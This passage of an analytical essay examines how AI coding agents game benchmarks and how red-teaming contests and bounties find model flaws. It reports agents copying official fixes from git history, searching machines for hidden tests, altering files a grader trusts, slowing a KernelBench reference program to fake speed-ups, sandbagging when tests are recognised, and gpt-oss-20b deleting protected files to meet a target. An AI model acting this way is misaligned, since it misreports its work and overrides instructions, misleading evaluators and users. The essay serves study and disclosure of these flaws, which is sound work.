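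Two months later, the benchmark's maintainers checked directly for copied answers by comparing the fixes in every submission to two of its leaderboards with the official ones, ignoring comments (SWE-bench, 2025). In SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7 percent matched exactly, or about 34 of 500. One submission from 2024 had a match rate of 78.7 percent, but it included predictions for more than 1,700 tasks outside the benchmark. Its match rate on the benchmark's own 500 tasks was an ordinary 3.2 percent.

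SWE-bench plans to run this check on all new submissions and question any with a match rate above 20 percent. That should catch wholesale copying, but an agent with an average match rate could copy about 65 more fixes word for word before reaching the threshold. A copied fix with a renamed variable would not count as a match.

### The same leak in other places

Fixing the official copy of a benchmark doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. In January 2026, four months after the report, users traced a high SWE-bench score by a new model, IQuest-Coder, to the same leak. The model's developer had not removed the later versions. Outsiders could find this out because the developer had published its transcripts, and one Hacker News commenter took that openness as a sign of an honest mistake.

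Evaluators can also protect themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks internet access.

By then some evaluators were moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that OpenAI recommended when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that the company Datacurve had found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cheated in more than 12 percent of the runs it reviewed. The runs with cheating made up about 25 percent of Opus 4.6's passes and 18 percent of Opus 4.7's.

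Datacurve had just launched a competing benchmark, so it had a reason to look for faults in this one. But others confirmed the flaw. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the nonprofit hid the history in its own copy and warns that the official copies might still be vulnerable.

The maintainers released a repaired version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe three changes that address copying and tampering:

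- They removed the later history from every task.
- They cut off the agent's internet access, apart from its connection to the model. One leading model had copied official fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up.
- They grade each fix in a fresh copy of the project. When some agents could no longer download a fix, they altered other files on the machine, which the old grader would have trusted.

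The second change led agents to try something else, so a third was needed. Even with all three changes, Rajan found fixes that passed without solving the task, including one that was just a table of the 16 queries in the test.

### Agents that keep looking

Agents still look for the answer after the repairs stop them from finding it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models from six developers on 20 hard tasks from three large projects, with three attempts at each task. Gui had removed the later versions of the projects and blocked internet access, so the models had no answers to find.

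Nearly every model looked anyway. A typical agent first tried to solve the problem honestly. When it got stuck, it checked for later versions of the project, then searched Git's raw storage for deleted ones. If that failed, it searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Agents rarely searched this way on easy problems.

Gui argues that the models learned to cheat in training environments that leaked the answer, disagreeing with a commenter in the Hacker News discussion who called cheating a sign of intelligence. Gui had no access to details of how the models were trained, but another developer's experiment supports the idea. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on tasks that still leaked the answer, where the model tended to earn rewards by looking up the later fix.

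The evidence is still indirect. The MiMo team counted suspicious commands, such as the one that lists every saved version, but programmers also use that command for ordinary reasons. Gui excludes simple uses of it but counts some other commands that could be innocent, such as listing the installed libraries. An agent might also have learned from ordinary programming that it is sensible to check whether someone has already fixed a bug.

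If Gui is right, the SWE-bench report came too late for some models. Developers build their own training tasks the way SWE-bench was built, and an agent trained on tasks that leak their answers may keep exploiting leaks even after the benchmark is fixed.

### A public challenge to find new flaws

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and invited outsiders to look for flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 each for previously unknown flaws. The judges included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that over 5,900 people took part and more than 600 entries appeared in the ranking.

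One entry, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), describes a behavior very close to an unintended strategy. It found that gpt-oss-20b pursued numerical targets so strongly that it often ignored other instructions. For example, when told to delete 90 percent of some files, it might delete important ones it had been told to keep. A developer looking only for harmful requests would probably have missed this, because cleaning up files is an ordinary task.

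Some of the recognized work also concerned how models and agents behave. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner received an honorable mention for studying how a model sandbags when it recognizes a test. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, was one of the ten winners. It says its findings show that people need to oversee whole agent systems as well as the models inside them.

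Other teams looked for ways around the model's safeguards. The team that MCML congratulated studied how to defeat safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a project, presented at the closing symposium, that got the model to accept made-up reasoning about an invented policy. These are real flaws, but they appear when someone attacks the model, whereas an unintended strategy can appear when a user asks for something ordinary.

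### What competitions and bounties pay for

Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition in attacking AI agents. It ranked people by their number of different successful attacks, or "breaks", and then by speed. The top five all had 924 breaks, which suggests that they had run out of things to break, so their order depended on who finished first, much like on a speedrunning leaderboard.

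A count like this makes scoring easy, but the organizers have to decide in advance what qualifies as a break. People judged the entries in the gpt-oss-20b challenge, so it could reward a flaw nobody had thought of. Judging entries takes much more work, though, and finders can't be sure beforehand what the judges will value.

Bounties for getting a model to give harmful answers can be even narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method that got the model to answer ten questions it was supposed to refuse. It offered no reward for reporting other behavior, such as an agent editing its own tests. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign an agreement not to disclose their prompts or findings.

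A bounty for surprising agent behavior would need a way to judge reports. For example, the organizers could require each report to include an ordinary task, a transcript in which the agent gets full marks without doing the task, and how often this happens in 20 runs. They could then repeat the runs and have a person read the transcripts. They would not need a list of forbidden actions, and finders would have a reason to record the steps that led to the behavior.

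### How the conditions compare with speedrunning

The table compares speedrunning an old console game with testing a downloaded model and testing a hosted one, which runs on the developer's computers.

| Condition | Old console game | gpt-oss-20b | Typical hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Yes | Yes | Only until the developer changes or withdraws it |
| Cheap resets | Yes, with an emulator | Yes, on a good laptop | Users usually pay for each attempt |
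| Access to internals | Memory, and sometimes reconstructed code | The model's weights | Little or none |
| Clear measure of success | Time | Judges' opinions | Depends on the program |
| Status for finders | Records and leaderboards | Prizes and a ranking | Limited if findings are secret |
| Low harm from publication | Usually | Varies | Varies |

An unchanging version matters because a discovery can take years, and others need to be able to check it. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, so outsiders could no longer use the model to study the fault. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-20b will never change, but OpenAI also can't repair it, so a published exploit will keep working on every existing copy.

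Infosecurity Magazine reports that gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which makes it easy to reset. Testers can also remove the usual randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next word. *Quant Fever* used this setting and found that 162 of 200 prompts trapped the model in an endless loop of reasoning. Another person with the same model and software should get nearly the same result. To reset an agent, though, testers must also restore the files and websites it has changed.

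An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows that access to internals can make a big difference. They asked a model to cheat on a KernelBench task, where the score is the reference program's time divided by the new kernel's time. Most cheats make the new kernel look fast. A model that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program instead, and got a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. This trick appeared twice with access to the grader's code and never in 49 attempts without it.

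Outsiders can often read a public benchmark's grader in the same way. A model's weights are harder to use. A speedrunner can read a character's speed from one number in a game's memory, but no single number in gpt-oss-20b represents its tendency to pursue targets.

A benchmark with public code and transcripts therefore meets more of these conditions than most models do. It has a fixed version, a grader people can read, and a score that looks suspicious when it is too high. This may be why outsiders have done so well at finding flaws in benchmarks. The same difference limits what we can learn about agents from the record, because outsiders see few transcripts of agents doing private work for customers.

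People who report findings also get some status. Sakana thanked @main_horse by name in its paper, which cost the company nothing. When a finding is kept secret, the finder gets money but no reputation, and nobody else can build on it as glitch hunters build on each other's discoveries.

### Legal protection and shared reports

Testing a hosted model can be risky for outsiders because their experiments may break the developer's terms of use. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers legally protect outsiders who test in good faith. They also called for standard flaw reports that testers could share with every developer whose system might have the same flaw.

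The SWE-bench case shows why sharing reports matters. The same leak turned up in IQuest-Coder's tests four months after the public report, and Datacurve reported it in SWE-Bench Pro four months after that. A private report to the SWE-bench team would have reached even fewer of the people who needed it. A standard report could have listed the affected copies, explained how to reproduce the leak and included a test to confirm the fix.

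Developers have adopted parts of this approach to varying degrees. The SWE-bench team discussed the benchmark's flaw in public, fixed it and made transcripts easier to inspect. OpenAI's challenge gave outsiders permission to attack one model and a place to report what they found. Its biology bounty gave permission only to approved outsiders, who had to agree to secrecy. None of these arrangements gives general protection to someone who notices strange behavior in a hosted agent while using it for something else.

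### The case against publishing exploits

People can copy an exploit once they have read about it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used the public reports about IQuest-Coder to build a different attack on SWE-bench. The attack could pass almost all the tasks by changing how the tests reported their results. Its purpose was to expose weak benchmarks, but someone who wanted a high score could have built the same attack.

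Models can copy exploits too. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of attacks on KernelBench and told Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. It succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when they told it to cheat and gave it no reports. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since in the first case the model had to use a particular trick, but they suggest that keeping the reports secret would have done very little to protect this benchmark.

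On Terminal-Bench, the reports may have helped more. The model succeeded 50 percent of the time with them and 39 percent without.

The same reports also helped test repairs. Zhong and colleagues had one model attack each grader and another repair it, then checked that an honest solution still passed. After the repairs, the published attacks on KernelBench never succeeded, and those on Terminal-Bench succeeded 39 percent of the time. Without public reports, the researchers could have tested the repairs only against attacks their own models had invented.

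Another danger is that exploits will enter the data used to train later models. Sakana suggested that others train models on its archive of kernels, but the system that wrote them had sometimes cheated. A developer who trained a model on the fastest kernels without checking them again could have taught it to cheat. Zhong and colleagues have released 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks, and Gui has also released transcripts. Both collections are valuable for research, but a careless developer could include them in training data.

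Nobody has yet measured how much published reports of exploits affect a model's behavior. The MiMo experiment shows that a model can learn an exploit without such reports, from the rewards it earns in a flawed environment. Keeping the flaw secret would have left more developers training models in that environment.

Someone who finds a flaw in a benchmark can reduce these risks by telling the maintainers first and publishing the details after they fix it. The finder can also describe the flaw without supplying working code, and label any transcripts so that developers can exclude them from training. Waiting for a fix helps much less with an open-weight model, because the fix won't reach the copies people already have. If the flaw helps someone get dangerous information, the finder may have to withhold the method permanently, but an agent's habit of copying answers from a project's history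 is much safer to publish.
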